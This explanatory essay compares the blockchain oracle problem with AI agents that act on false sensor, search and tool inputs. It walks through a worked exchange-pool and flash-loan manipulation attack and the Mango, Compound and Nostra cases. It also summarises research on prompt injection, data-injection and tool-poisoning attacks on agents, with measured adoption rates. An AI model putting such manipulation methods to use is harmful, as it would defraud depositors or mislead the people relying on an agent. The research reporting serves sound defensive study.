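# What the blockchain oracle problem teaches about trusting an AI agent's perceptions

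## Why an intact record can be false, in ledgers and in AI agents

The blockchain oracle problem is the difficulty of supplying true facts about the outside world to a system that can check only its own records. Developers have worked on it since the early years of Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, largely because so much money depends on it. AI agents face a version of the same problem. An agent here is a language model, or a robot run by one, that repeatedly observes, decides and acts using tools. It acts on sensor readings, search results and the outputs of other programs, any of which may be false.

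### Ledgers, smart contracts and oracles

A ledger here is a shared record whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. A blockchain is one way to build such a record, using many computers, or nodes, that each keep a copy. The nodes group new entries into blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) of the previous block. If someone alters an old entry, the hash of its block no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other nodes can detect the change.

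*Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such a ledger as "tamper evident and tamper resistant", which is more accurate than the common term "immutable". A longer competing chain can replace the newest blocks. Anyone who controls more than half of the resources used to produce blocks can rewrite recent history, at great expense. In 2016, after an attacker took $50 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, most Ethereum users moved to a new version of the chain that returned the money. These limits are well understood, but the oracle problem arises even when the ledger works perfectly.

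A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money when fixed conditions are met. A crop insurance contract, for example, might pay a farmer if rainfall stays below a set level. Each node runs the contract's code independently, and all nodes must reach the same result because there is no central office to settle a disagreement.

That requirement stops a contract from looking up data outside the chain. Suppose the code told every node to fetch the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, from a website. The price moves constantly, so two nodes that fetch it a second apart may get different answers, and a node that checks the transaction the next day will get another. *Oracles*, a page in Ethereum's developer documentation, gives the example of one node computing 3 and another computing 7. The nodes then no longer agree on who owns what. So a contract can use only data that are already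 on the chain or that somebody passes to it.

An oracle is a service that brings facts from outside a blockchain to smart contracts. In a common arrangement, a smart contract sends a request to the oracle's own contract, which logs it. A program running outside the blockchain watches that log, queries a website or a sensor, and submits a transaction that records the answer in the ledger. An oracle that reports the price of an asset is called a price feed.

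Every node now reads the same stored number, so the nodes agree again, but only on what the oracle wrote. If the oracle wrote 7 when the market price was 3, every node will compute the same wrong payment. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts losses from 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022 at over $400 million. It also cites a survey of 142 journal papers on blockchain applications, only 15% of which considered the role of oracles.

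Yaga and colleagues point out that this problem affects digital systems of every kind, not just blockchains. If a sensor breaks or a person enters false data, the system will store the error as readily as the truth.

### Integrity, authenticity and truth

People tend to confuse the integrity, authenticity and truth of data. Data have integrity if nobody has altered them since someone recorded or sent them. They are authentic if they come from the source they name. They are true if they match the state of the world they describe.

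Suppose a clerk at a university registry ticks the wrong line, and the university issues a degree certificate to Pat, who left after the first year. The university's software adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and anyone can check with the matching public key. The software then writes the file's hash to a blockchain. Although Pat has no degree, the certificate passes when an employer checks it years later. The hash matches, so the file has integrity, and the signature matches the university's public key, so the file is authentic.

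Better cryptography would not have caught this, because the cryptography worked correctly. A certificate can also be true but not authentic, as when a real graduate loses the original and forges a replacement.

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for such documents, states that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." It distinguishes verification, which establishes that a statement is current and really came from the issuer, from validation, in which the employer decides by its own rules whether to rely on the statement. The standard doesn't cover methods of validation, so it gives the employer no procedure for deciding whether to believe the university.

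Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, discusses a similar case involving MIT certificates. A forger can upload a false certificate to a blockchain but cannot sign it as MIT, so anyone who checks the signature will spot the forgery. Even if MIT itself uploads a certificate, being on the chain does not make its content true. Caldarelli considers it laughable that a renowned university would upload a fake. That seems fair for deliberate fraud by the university, but a clerk could still enter something false by mistake. Either way, an employer who trusts the certificate is trusting the university, and the chain adds nothing to that trust.

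Engineers' vocabulary can hide the difference between an intact record and a true one. Ethereum's *Oracles* page lists correctness as a requirement for oracles, but explains it as authenticity plus integrity, a standard Pat's certificate would meet.

### From event to action

Information about an event passes through several steps before a machine acts on it, and a falsehood can enter at any of them. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs a refrigerated store of vaccines and insulin, which it must keep between 2 and 8 °C. It reads three thermometers, checks the electricity price that a supplier quotes online, and searches the web for notices from manufacturers or regulators recalling faulty batches. It can run the compressor, choose when to buy electricity, and lock away or destroy stock. A pharmacist oversees it from a screen and can stop it.

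| Link | Price feed on a blockchain | Medicine store |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Traders buy and sell an asset | The air around the vials warms |
| Measurement | An exchange publishes the latest price | A thermometer turns the temperature into a number |
| Transport | Reporters sign the price and send it to the chain | The reading crosses the building's network |
| Combination | A contract takes the median of several reports | Software merges the three readings |
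| Interpretation | A lending contract compares the price with a fixed threshold | The agent judges whether the stock is at risk |
| Action | The contract sells a borrower's collateral | The agent starts the compressor or discards a batch |

A reporter, in this table and generally, is one machine, person or model that submits an observation for others to combine with theirs.

The agent's inputs join the chain at different points. A thermometer reading enters at measurement, and the store's owner controls every link after that. A search result enters much later. Somebody noticed a fault in a batch and wrote it up, other sites copied the text, and a search engine ranked the copies. By the time a paragraph reaches the agent, other people have done the measuring, the combining and much of the interpreting, and the agent saw none of it. A tool's output may be only a measurement, such as a temperature,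 or it may include an interpretation, such as "stock safe".

Memory is a stranger input because it contains the agent's own earlier interpretations. If the agent noted in March that a batch was under recall, in June it may read the note without reopening the notice. According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), once agents have copied, compressed and paraphrased information across several systems, no single platform can easily reconstruct where it came from. The paper proposes a shared index that keeps the original material off the chain and records hashes, signatures and timestamps on the ledger so that someone can check the material later. As with Pat's certificate, the ledger supports checking the record, while other mechanisms have to assess whether the knowledge is true.

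A signature protects only part of this chain. If the thermometer signs each reading, the store can detect any alteration from transport onward, but it can't tell from the signature whether the reading was true in the first place. Someone who holds an ice pack against the probe is spoofing the sensor, that is, making it report something untrue, and the resulting reading is intact and authentic but false.

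### Caldarelli's argument that AI cannot replace a trusted source

In the journal version of the paper on AI and oracles, Caldarelli (2025) argues that a capable model can help with this gap by comparing each claim with everything else it can find and rejecting what looks wrong. But it cannot solve the problem, which he calls "epistemological rather than purely technical". Better components do not change the limits on what a system can know about the world outside itself.

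Much of the case rests on earlier attempts to fix the oracle problem, which changed whom the user had to trust but never removed the need to trust someone. Oraclize, an early oracle service, attached a cryptographic proof that data had arrived unaltered from a named source, but the source could still be wrong. Orisi, built for Bitcoin, asked several reporters instead of one, but they could collude, or one person could pose as many. Truthcoin, proposed in 2014, aimed to make lying unprofitable, but it was still in development more than a decade later.

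On this account, AI is the next repair in the series. An anomaly-detection model can flag a sudden price jump, but genuine prices also jump, and the model will miss a false price close to the expected one. A language model that extracts facts from documents will also extract their errors. Having several models vote may not help if they learned from similar texts and lack the same knowledge, since they may all invent the same answer. The model also adds a component that users must trust without replacing any part of the oracle, which must still deliver the model's answer to the blockchain.

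This is a position paper without new measurements, and its most interesting number comes from researchers at Chainlink, an oracle provider. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 decide the outcomes of bets on Polymarket, a site where people wager on real events, and it was right in up to 89% of 1,660 cases. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. The result supports Caldarelli because GPT-4 did best on questions with clear official data, such as sports results, where a trustworthy source already existed.

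I think the argument supports only a narrow claim, that no amount of processing turns a report into an observation of the event. It doesn't rule out acting on reports, since every belief about the world rests on some instrument or witness that could be doubted, and people run hospitals anyway. A model might distrust a recall notice because it lacks the usual batch details, but the model's idea of what is usual came from its training data, which is another source that could be doubted. Filtering can still make successful lies rarer and harder to pull off. Caldarelli accepts this, and recommends combining AI with cryptographic proofs, economic incentives and accountable governance. How much remaining risk is tolerable depends on the consequences of acting on a false input.

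### Channels that adversaries can write to

A price feed draws on a short list of sources that somebody chose. An agent with web access has no such list, which is the starting point of *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025). US Air Force colonel John Boyd described a fighter pilot's decisions as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. An enemy could jam the pilot's radar or hide from it, but radar returns still obeyed physics, and tampering with the instrument required physical access. Text on the web has no such constraints, because anyone can publish it and make any claim in it.

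Schneier and Raghavan consider this problem inherent, so a patch could not fix it. People want agents to read what strangers have written because that is where the information is, and attackers can use the same channel. Eliminating hallucination, the tendency of models to make up facts, would therefore not be enough, because an agent could interpret every input accurately and still do the wrong thing throughout.

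A falsehood at one stage of the loop carries into later stages, because each tool call relies on the earlier stages without checking them. Memory makes the falsehood last longer, and an operator can remove it only by wiping the agent's stored context, which also deletes everything else there. A faster loop makes the problem worse because it leaves less time for checking.

From this they derive a trilemma: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure one must check everything slowly, because AI cannot do the checking. A fast and secure one must be a deliberately limited model. The essay asserts each of these claims in a single sentence, without proof.

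There is a trade-off between how smart an agent is and how secure it is, at least for one kind of attack. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, discuss designs that derive the agent's sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so that nothing the agent reads from outside can add a step. This protects strongly against planted commands, but it also makes the agent less useful, since in many tasks the right plan depends on what the agent finds along the way. Relaxing the separation between the plan and outside content restores some usefulness at some risk.

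For evidence, as opposed to commands, Qu and colleagues find no comparable wall. An agent that has to decide whether a batch is under recall must read the notice. They express the ideal as a formula. Let *J(q, d)* be the decision an agent reaches on a question *q* after reading untrusted data *d*. The agent's judgment is sound if

*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

for every insertion *δ* that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. Self-praise in a scientific paper under review is an insertion of that kind, and it should leave the reviewer's verdict unmoved. A forged recall notice is different. A careful reasoner with nothing else to go on would change the answer because of it, so the requirement does not cover it. An agent could satisfy the formula perfectly and still destroy good insulin.

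That is a problem for the trilemma's "smart and secure" corner, because slow, careful reading doesn't protect an agent from a false fact if nothing the agent can access contradicts it.

Other parts of the trilemma are too pessimistic. AI can do some of the checking. In the experiments in *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), agents that could compare one tool with another accepted planted falsehoods in 0–25% of cases, down from 100%. An operator can also let an agent take some actions faster than others. The medicine store can adjust its compressor every minute on unchecked readings, because a minute's error does little harm. It can lock away a suspect batch immediately, then wait a day for confirmation before destroying it.

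The trilemma rests on a broader premise, that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A Nonny Bunny, a commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay, objects that shops and hospitals are made up of fallible people and work rather well. The objection is right about independent errors but weaker against an adversary, who may be able to corrupt several parts at once. The trilemma is sound as a warning that checking makes an agent slower or less capable, but it fails as a law about agents.

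### Where an agent is unlike a contract

A contract reads one number in a fixed format and applies a fixed rule to it. If the feed reports 7 instead of 3, the contract may pay out a ruinous sum, but the wrong number cannot change the rule or name a new recipient. The store's recall notices arrive as free text, so they can contain commands as well as false claims. A notice could falsely say that a sound batch is contaminated. It could also include an order to unlock the doors, which the agent may mistake for an instruction from its operator. Security researchers call planting such commands prompt injection.

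A planted command makes the agent abandon its task for the attacker's, while false data leaves it working on its own task from false premises. In the attacks that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues study, the agent "receives false facts, not false instructions", and reasons correctly from them. A defence against one kind of attack may do little against the other. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that defences which held planted commands to a success rate of 0.0–0.7% still let disguised false data through in up to 50% of cases. The false data problem resembles the oracle problem, but planted commands have no real counterpart in a price feed, so the history of oracles offers less guidance on them.

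Agents also need answers to questions that nobody listed beforehand. The designers of a price feed know the question in advance, so they can pick reporters, agree on a format and set limits on plausible values before any money is at stake. The store's thermometers and power price fit that pattern well enough. But if the cooling fails one night, the agent may need to find out whether a particular insulin survives forty minutes at 11 °C. No panel of reporters has been chosen for that question, so a search engine selects the sources on the spot, and one of them may be a page that an attacker wrote months earlier.

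An agent has one advantage over a contract, which is that it can question its input. A contract that receives a price of zero will act on zero unless its programmer foresaw the case. An agent can notice that a recall notice cites a batch number in the wrong format, look for a second source, or ask the pharmacist. But agents do this unevenly. The models that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested accepted planted facts every time under directed questions, and in 3–55% of cases under open-ended ones. This ability is also hard to audit, because a language model may question a notice on one run and accept the identical notice on the next, whereas anyone can rerun a contract on the same input and get the same result.

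## How a manipulated price feed turns into a loss

A wrong price does harm only when a contract pays out money because of it. Contracts routinely pay out based on prices in decentralised finance (DeFi), which replaces banks and exchanges with smart contracts. An attacker needs only two of DeFi's basic tools, the exchange pool and the lending contract, to turn a misleading price into a theft, and doesn't have to tamper with the oracle that connects them.

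### How an exchange pool sets a price

On an ordinary exchange, a buyer has to find a seller. An exchange pool is a smart contract that takes the other side of every trade. It holds reserves of two assets, such as a token and dollars, and anyone can put in one and take out the other. (The dollars are really stablecoins, tokens whose issuers try to keep them worth one dollar each.) A common design follows a single rule. Fees aside, the token reserve times the dollar reserve must stay constant:

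*x · y = k*

Here *x* is the number of tokens in the pool and *y* is the number of dollars. For a very small purchase, the price of a token is *y / x*.

A hypothetical pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000, so a token costs $0.10. A trader adds $900,000. The dollar reserve is now ten times as large, so the token reserve must shrink to a tenth of its size, and the trader receives the other 900,000 tokens.

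| | Tokens in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Price of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| After the trade | 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |

The price has risen a hundredfold, although the trader paid only $1 per token on average. In general, multiplying the dollar reserve by *m* divides the token reserve by *m*, so the price rises by a factor of *m*². A trader can therefore move the price of a small pool with little money.

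If the trader stopped there, they would lose money. Anyone who owned tokens elsewhere could sell them into the pool, starting at nearly $10 each, and these sales would soon push the price back to its original ten cents, leaving the trader with 900,000 tokens at that price. To make money, the trader has to use the $10 price before it falls.

### Borrowing against the inflated token

A lending contract offers a way to do that. Savers deposit dollars to earn interest, and borrowers take those dollars out after depositing tokens as collateral. The contract can't check a borrower's identity or sue anyone, so it protects savers by requiring collateral worth more than the loan. It multiplies the number of tokens deposited by the price from its oracle and lends up to a fixed share of the result, say 50%. If the debt later grows too large relative to the collateral's value, outsiders may repay some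 of it and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation.

The trader deposits the 900,000 tokens. The oracle reads the pool and reports a price of $10 per token, so the contract values the deposit at $9 million and lends $4.5 million. The trader never repays the loan, which leaves a profit of $3.6 million after subtracting the $900,000 spent on tokens.

The savers now have a claim on 900,000 tokens that nobody will buy at $10. Once other holders' sales have returned the pool to its original state, selling the whole deposit into it would raise about $47,000.

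The 50% limit was supposed to prevent this, but it copes only with ordinary price swings. If the attacker multiplies the pool's dollars by *m*, the price rises by a factor of *m*², and the tokens bought count as collateral worth *m* times what they cost. In the example, the price rose a hundredfold, so tokens bought for $900,000 counted as $9 million. With a 50% limit, the attacker breaks even at *m* = 2, where the price has quadrupled, and profits from any larger push, as long as the savers' deposits are big enough to cover the loan.

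The contract values all 900,000 tokens at ten dollars each, but ten dollars is the price of only the next token. If the attacker immediately sold them all back to the pool, the price would fall along the same curve it had risen, and the sale would return the original $900,000, a tenth of the contract's valuation.

An attacker who already owns tokens can make more money. Suppose the attacker quietly bought 450,000 earlier for $45,000. After pushing the price to $10, the attacker deposits those tokens, borrows $2.25 million against them, and sells the 900,000 newly bought tokens back to the pool. If the pool charges 0.3% per trade and nobody else trades in between, buying and reselling the 900,000 tokens costs only about $540.

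### Flash loans

The attacker doesn't need to own the $900,000, because a flash loan can supply it. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and if one fails, the blockchain cancels them all. In a flash loan, the lender's contract transfers the money in an early step and checks at the end that it has come back. If it hasn't, the whole transaction is cancelled, including the loan. The lender therefore runs no risk of default and can lend huge sums to strangers without collateral.

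With a flash loan, the hypothetical attack fits in one transaction. The attacker borrows $900,000, buys the tokens, deposits them, borrows $4.5 million from the lending contract, repays the flash loan and keeps the rest. Other traders cannot correct the price partway through, because their trades cannot run between the steps of a single transaction. If the attack fails, the attacker loses only the transaction fee, according to *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog.

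Most flash loans are not used for theft. *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, a Bank of Canada paper, puts flash lending at over $2 trillion in 2024 on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. When a token sells for less in one pool than in another, a trader can borrow the money to close the gap, which makes prices more accurate.

A flash loan lets an attacker act without their own capital, but they must repay it within the same transaction. If the lending contract uses a price averaged over the past half hour, a spike that lasts for a single transaction barely changes that average. An attacker with their own capital can still hold the price up for longer, or find a feed that doesn't average.

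### Mango Markets

In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a DeFi trading and lending platform. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He held MNGO perpetuals, which are contracts that track the token's price and never expire. The rising price made his perpetuals more valuable, and the platform accepted them as collateral for loans from other users' deposits.

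Eisenberg openly called what he had done a legal trading strategy that used a flaw in the platform's design. In 2024 a jury found him guilty of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors could still pursue the two vacated charges. Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal on 22 December 2025, and the appeal appears to be still pending. Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026) lists a contract suit between Eisenberg and Mango Labs, a company behind the platform, that has been before a federal court in Wyoming since January 2026.

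The wire fraud ruling depended on whether Eisenberg had told Mango Markets anything false. Prosecutors argued that he implied his collateral was valuable when he pressed the "borrow" button. The judge answered that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg hadn't misrepresented anything. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to pay the money back.

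On appeal, the prosecutors say that the word "borrow" implies repayment, and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts healthy. They also argue that a self-executing program is not a special kind of victim, because banks approve loans by computer too, and because people controlled Mango's software and could pause it, as they did after the attack.

The judge's phrase "actual value" overstates what the platform measured, whatever the appeal court decides about "borrow". The software measured a price that one man had pushed up by trading with himself and used it to calculate a false value for his holdings, so he did not need to state one himself.

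The trades that moved the price can still be unlawful, even if the platform's code permitted the loan. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets the ruling to mean that a platform's functions can help define what its users may expect of each other on that platform. The court did not extend that reasoning to Eisenberg's alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms, which it judged by the effect on the broader market. This offers depositors little comfort, because a court can act only after the contract has paid out.

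### Compound's DAI liquidations

A brief price spike can also hurt borrowers who have done nothing unusual. Many users of Compound, a lending platform on Ethereum, had borrowed a stablecoin called DAI. In November 2020 the price of DAI briefly rose to about $1.30 on Coinbase, the exchange that supplied Compound's price. Compound's contracts then valued every DAI debt 30% higher, and liquidators seized collateral from borrowers with roughly $90 million of loans.

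Suppose a borrower has $150 of ether as collateral and owes 100 DAI, and the loan can be liquidated when the debt exceeds 75% of the collateral's value. At $1.00 per DAI, the debt is 67% of the collateral, and the loan is safe. At $1.30, it is 87%, and anyone may repay part of the debt and take ether at a discount. If DAI returns to $1.00 an hour later, the borrower doesn't get the ether back.

It remains unclear whether somebody pushed the price up on purpose or it jumped because the market was thin. The contracts would have done the same in either case. *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* cites the Compound incident when recommending time-averaged prices, but cautions that an outlier may be correct and that an average may not be the true value. If DAI had permanently risen to $1.30, an average would have hidden this from the lenders for a while.

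### Nostra

In the most recent of these cases, Nostra, a lending platform on the Starknet blockchain, disclosed on 17 September 2026 that one account had borrowed about $3.5 million against Nostra's own token, NSTR. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), an article about the theft on a site that covers DeFi attacks, cites an independent researcher's estimate that the oracle had overpriced the token by a factor of about 8,306. The same researcher calculated that the NSTR behind the loan was worth roughly $421.

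The security firm BlockSec traced the attack, which used no flash loan, through public transactions. The attacker created a new pool for trading NSTR against SolvBTC, a token linked to bitcoin, and deposited about 1.5 SolvBTC at prices far from NSTR's market price. GeckoTerminal, a service that tracks token prices, seems to have chosen the new pool as a reference for NSTR because of the deposit's size. A small purchase in the pool then raised the quoted price from a fraction of a cent to just over $99.

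Pragma, the oracle that Nostra used, had received a sound quote from another source, AVNU, ten minutes and forty seconds before the false one. It blended the two quotes, though it could have rejected both because they disagreed so wildly.

The reported numbers are consistent with a simple average. Halfway between $99 and almost nothing is about $49.50, and dividing that by 8,306 gives a true price of about $0.006, a fraction of a cent. The honest quote therefore halved the error, which was useless against a lie of this size. (A median would have done no better, because the median of two numbers is their average.)

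A much cruder check would have caught the problem. Outside trackers valued all NSTR in circulation at about $550,000 that morning. Not even the entire supply could have backed a $3.5 million loan, let alone one account's holding.

Nostra had already stopped lending against two other tokens in March 2025, after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and had admitted that it had no fallback source. Pragma says it had also warned Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk. Nostra had not published its own analysis by 23 September, so the account of GeckoTerminal's role relies on outsiders' reconstructions, but the pool and the purchase are recorded on the public ledger.

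GoPlus, another security firm, traced the attacker's purchases of NSTR back to March and August, before the rigged pool existed. This resembles the version of the invented attack in which the attacker stocks up on tokens first. Nobody watching the ledger in March would have had much reason to flag an account for buying a small token.

Nostra paused its lending, withdrawals and liquidations, but some of the money had already left. About eleven hours after the disclosure, the security firm PeckShield reported that roughly $1.92 million had moved to Ethereum.

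### A bent market and a forged report

A price feed can deliver a price that causes losses either because someone forged the report or because someone manipulated the market it describes. In a forgery, the reported price differs from the one the source observed. For example, a thief might steal a reporter's secret key and use it to sign an invented price. Better control of keys and stronger proofs of origin help against forgery because the false price is introduced after the observation.

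A signature protects a price on its way from the market to the contract, but if the price was already distorted in the market, the contract will still pay out on it. At Mango Markets, someone changed the market itself, and the platform's price followed. In the invented attack, an honest reporter who read the pool's reserves would have sent $10, and ten honest reporters would have all sent the same price with valid signatures. At Compound, Coinbase's signature on the price of DAI was genuine.

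Nostra's case is more complicated because the price sources disagreed. The attacker did not touch the market that AVNU quoted, but built a separate one in which the token cost $99. GeckoTerminal quoted that second pool, which was real, so a proof that the quote came from GeckoTerminal would have passed. Catching the problem required asking whether the pool deserved any weight.

In these cases, data that is intact, authentic and true can still lead to a loss. Pat's degree certificate was intact and authentic but false, whereas the statement "The last trade in this pool took place at $99" has all three properties. The loss occurs because the lending contract uses that statement to answer a different question, which is how much money the lender could recover by selling the collateral.

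Any measurement that stands in for something else has this weakness, and whether a reading is bent or forged depends on what it is supposed to describe. The thermometer with the ice pack against it correctly measures the temperature of its own probe, but not of the air around the vaccines, so testing only whether the thermometer works won't reveal the problem.

The risk also depends on who can choose where the price comes from. Moving the price of a heavily traded currency takes a lot of money, but Nostra's attacker needed only a small pool and a service that would include it, because nobody had fixed in advance which pools counted. An AI agent that lets a search engine choose its sources gives strangers a similar way to influence what it reads.

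### Loss figures and the move towards flaws in contract logic

Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchain transactions, estimated that oracle manipulation caused over $400 million in losses in 2022, a figure that *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* repeats from a secondary source. If the estimate includes Mango Markets, that one attack accounts for more than a quarter of the year's losses. Because so few large events make up the annual total, it is weak evidence of how often a typical feed fails.

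*Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a longer record, a peer-reviewed study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger published in the *Journal of Financial Crime* in 2026. Hall and Stieger searched 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 72 flash loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. All 254 successful DeFi attacks in that period cost a total of $6.568 billion, so flash loans played a part in about 18% of the losses.

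Hall and Stieger divided the flash loan attacks into those that manipulate a price feed and those that exploit a flaw in a contract's own logic. One such flaw, reentrancy, lets an attacker call a contract again before it has finished updating its records, and so withdraw the same money twice. Logic flaws caused 28% of flash loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that, so the share from price manipulation fell from 72% to 45%.

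Price manipulation's share of losses can fall even if the losses themselves don't. If price manipulation had cost $100 million in each period while losses from logic flaws rose from $39 million to $122 million, the percentages would be the same as those reported. Defences for price feeds may also have worked, leading attackers to move on to other methods. Chowdhary leans towards this explanation, describing bad price data as a fixable problem. It is plausible because averaging prices over time blocks the kind of spike that a flash loan produces.

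The percentages also depend heavily on a few large thefts. Thefts of $10 million or more made up over 88% of the losses. The largest attack took $197 million and one attack on a voting system took $181 million, together 31% of the total. Moving one such theft to the other period or category could change the trend considerably.

The study is also a limited way to judge oracles because it counts only flash loan attacks. It would exclude an attack like the one on Nostra, which used no flash loan and happened more than two years after the data end. If averaging drove attackers from flash loans to slower manipulation with their own money, the study would show an improvement even though the feeds remained open to attack. The study suggests that price manipulation within a single transaction has probably become harder, but it can't show whether contracts now receive better prices overall.

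Hall and Stieger call flash loan attacks significant "but not existential". Losses exceeded 0.5% of the value users borrowed through flash loans in only one six-month period. But the flash lender gets its money back even when an attack succeeds, and the depositors in some other contract bear the loss. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of the danger to depositors, though it is a fair measure of the danger to flash lending as a business.

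### When an agent reads a bent quantity correctly

Suppose the agent that runs the medicine store can also sign contracts for electricity. It normally pays the market price, around $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, but it can lock in a fixed rate for a year if prices look dangerously high. A supplier that trades in the small local market pushes the price to $0.90 for ten minutes and, during that time, offers the store a year's supply at $0.60. The agent correctly reads the market price, compares it with the offer and signs. If the store uses 20,000 kilowatt-hours that year, it will pay $8,000 more than it would have at the usual price.

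The data would have passed every check, because the price came from the real market over a secure connection and a second website would have shown the same $0.90. Comparing tools helped the agents that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested, but it works only if at least one tool has access to a fact that contradicts the others. When someone has manipulated the quantity being measured, all the tools may agree.

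Agents also rely on numbers that others can manipulate outside financial markets. A shopping agent may choose a seller by its number of good reviews, and a coding agent may choose a software package by its number of downloads. Both counts can be accurate even if the seller bought the reviews and the package's author used a script to download it repeatedly. The agent uses each count as a stand-in for quality, much as the lending contract used the last price as a stand-in for what the collateral would sell for.

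An agent can guard against a manipulated price in ways a lending contract can't, if its operator gives it the time and the instructions. It can look up last week's electricity price, notice that the supplier offering the contract also trades in the market, and ask the pharmacist before committing to a one-year contract. To do so, it has to consider that a price it has already verified may still have been manipulated, and ask who could have moved the price and who gains if the agent acts on it.

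## How often AI agents act on false inputs

Unlike a contract, an agent can question its inputs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often agents do so. In most of them, researchers took a working agent and falsified what one of its tools or sensors reported, without changing its instructions.

### Fourteen models and three unreliable tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models at Seoul National University. They gave each model three tools and altered only the part of a tool's output that affected the answer.

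The first tool was web search. Agents answered 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a public collection that labels each question by how fast its answer changes. They wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly. Another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance. One version used a plausible wrong answer, so an agent that looked up the German chancellor might read that it was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. A second took the wrong answer from an unrelated question, so the results might name "11" as chancellor. A third used invented people, such as Teslan Fengrave, or absurd numbers and dates.

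The second tool was a sub-agent, a language model that reads documents for the main agent. The main agent had to summarise three papers or novels, and the sub-agent sent it five sentences on each, without the original text. In the plausible version, one of the summary's main claims was false. The other version kept all the true claims and added a false one.

The third was a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes. Agents used it on 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number it returned by a factor of up to 2 in the plausible version and up to 101 in the other. They also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

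The adoption rate is how often an agent repeats the false content in its final answer, among the cases where it received it. The override rate is the same measure, restricted to questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | Adoption, plausible falsehood | Adoption, other falsehoods | Override, plausible falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
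| Web search | 68.0% | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented answer) | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 27.3% (added claim) | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 24.5% (larger error) | 33.5% |

Agents accepted nonsensical answers, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, about one time in eight. They accepted invented answers three times as often, probably because a made-up name fits the question.

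Adoption rates varied widely between models, and a model's rate with one tool was a poor guide to its rate with another. With web search, rates ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor, the lowest rate of all, but 67.7% of those from web search.

Errors also built up when a task needed two tools. In one test, six models had to find a literary fact and use it in a calculation. The models got over 98% of the answers right when the tools returned correct results, and 20–26% when both returned false ones.

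### When trusting the tool is reasonable

A high adoption rate doesn't by itself prove bad judgment, because agents need their tools to learn some facts. A model can't know who became chancellor after its training ended, and an agent that ignored its search results would be useless. If every result names the wrong person, repeating that name may be the best the agent can do.

The override rate partly answers this objection because it covers only questions the model could answer without a tool. Yang and colleagues asked each question three times without a tool and counted the model as knowing the answer if it was right at least twice. False search results still displaced more than half of these answers. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results. In arithmetic, the four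 GPT models solved 85–94% of the problems unaided, but reported the executor's wrong number on 49–60% of those.

However, deferring to a fresh search can be sensible even when a model's memory is correct, because the model can't reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and a fact such as who is chancellor may change next month. This reason doesn't apply to facts that never change, for which the override rate was also above one half. The search test was harsh, since the altered results all supported the same falsehood and searching again returned more of them, so a person with a faint memory of Laika might have accepted it too.

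The objection is weakest for arithmetic, because it never goes out of date and the models could redo it themselves. In another test, six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers that came from the executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in a message. The two set-ups also differed in whether the agent had a tool and in how the conversation ran, so the source of the number may not explain the whole gap. Even so, these models could clearly reject the false numbers in some settings.

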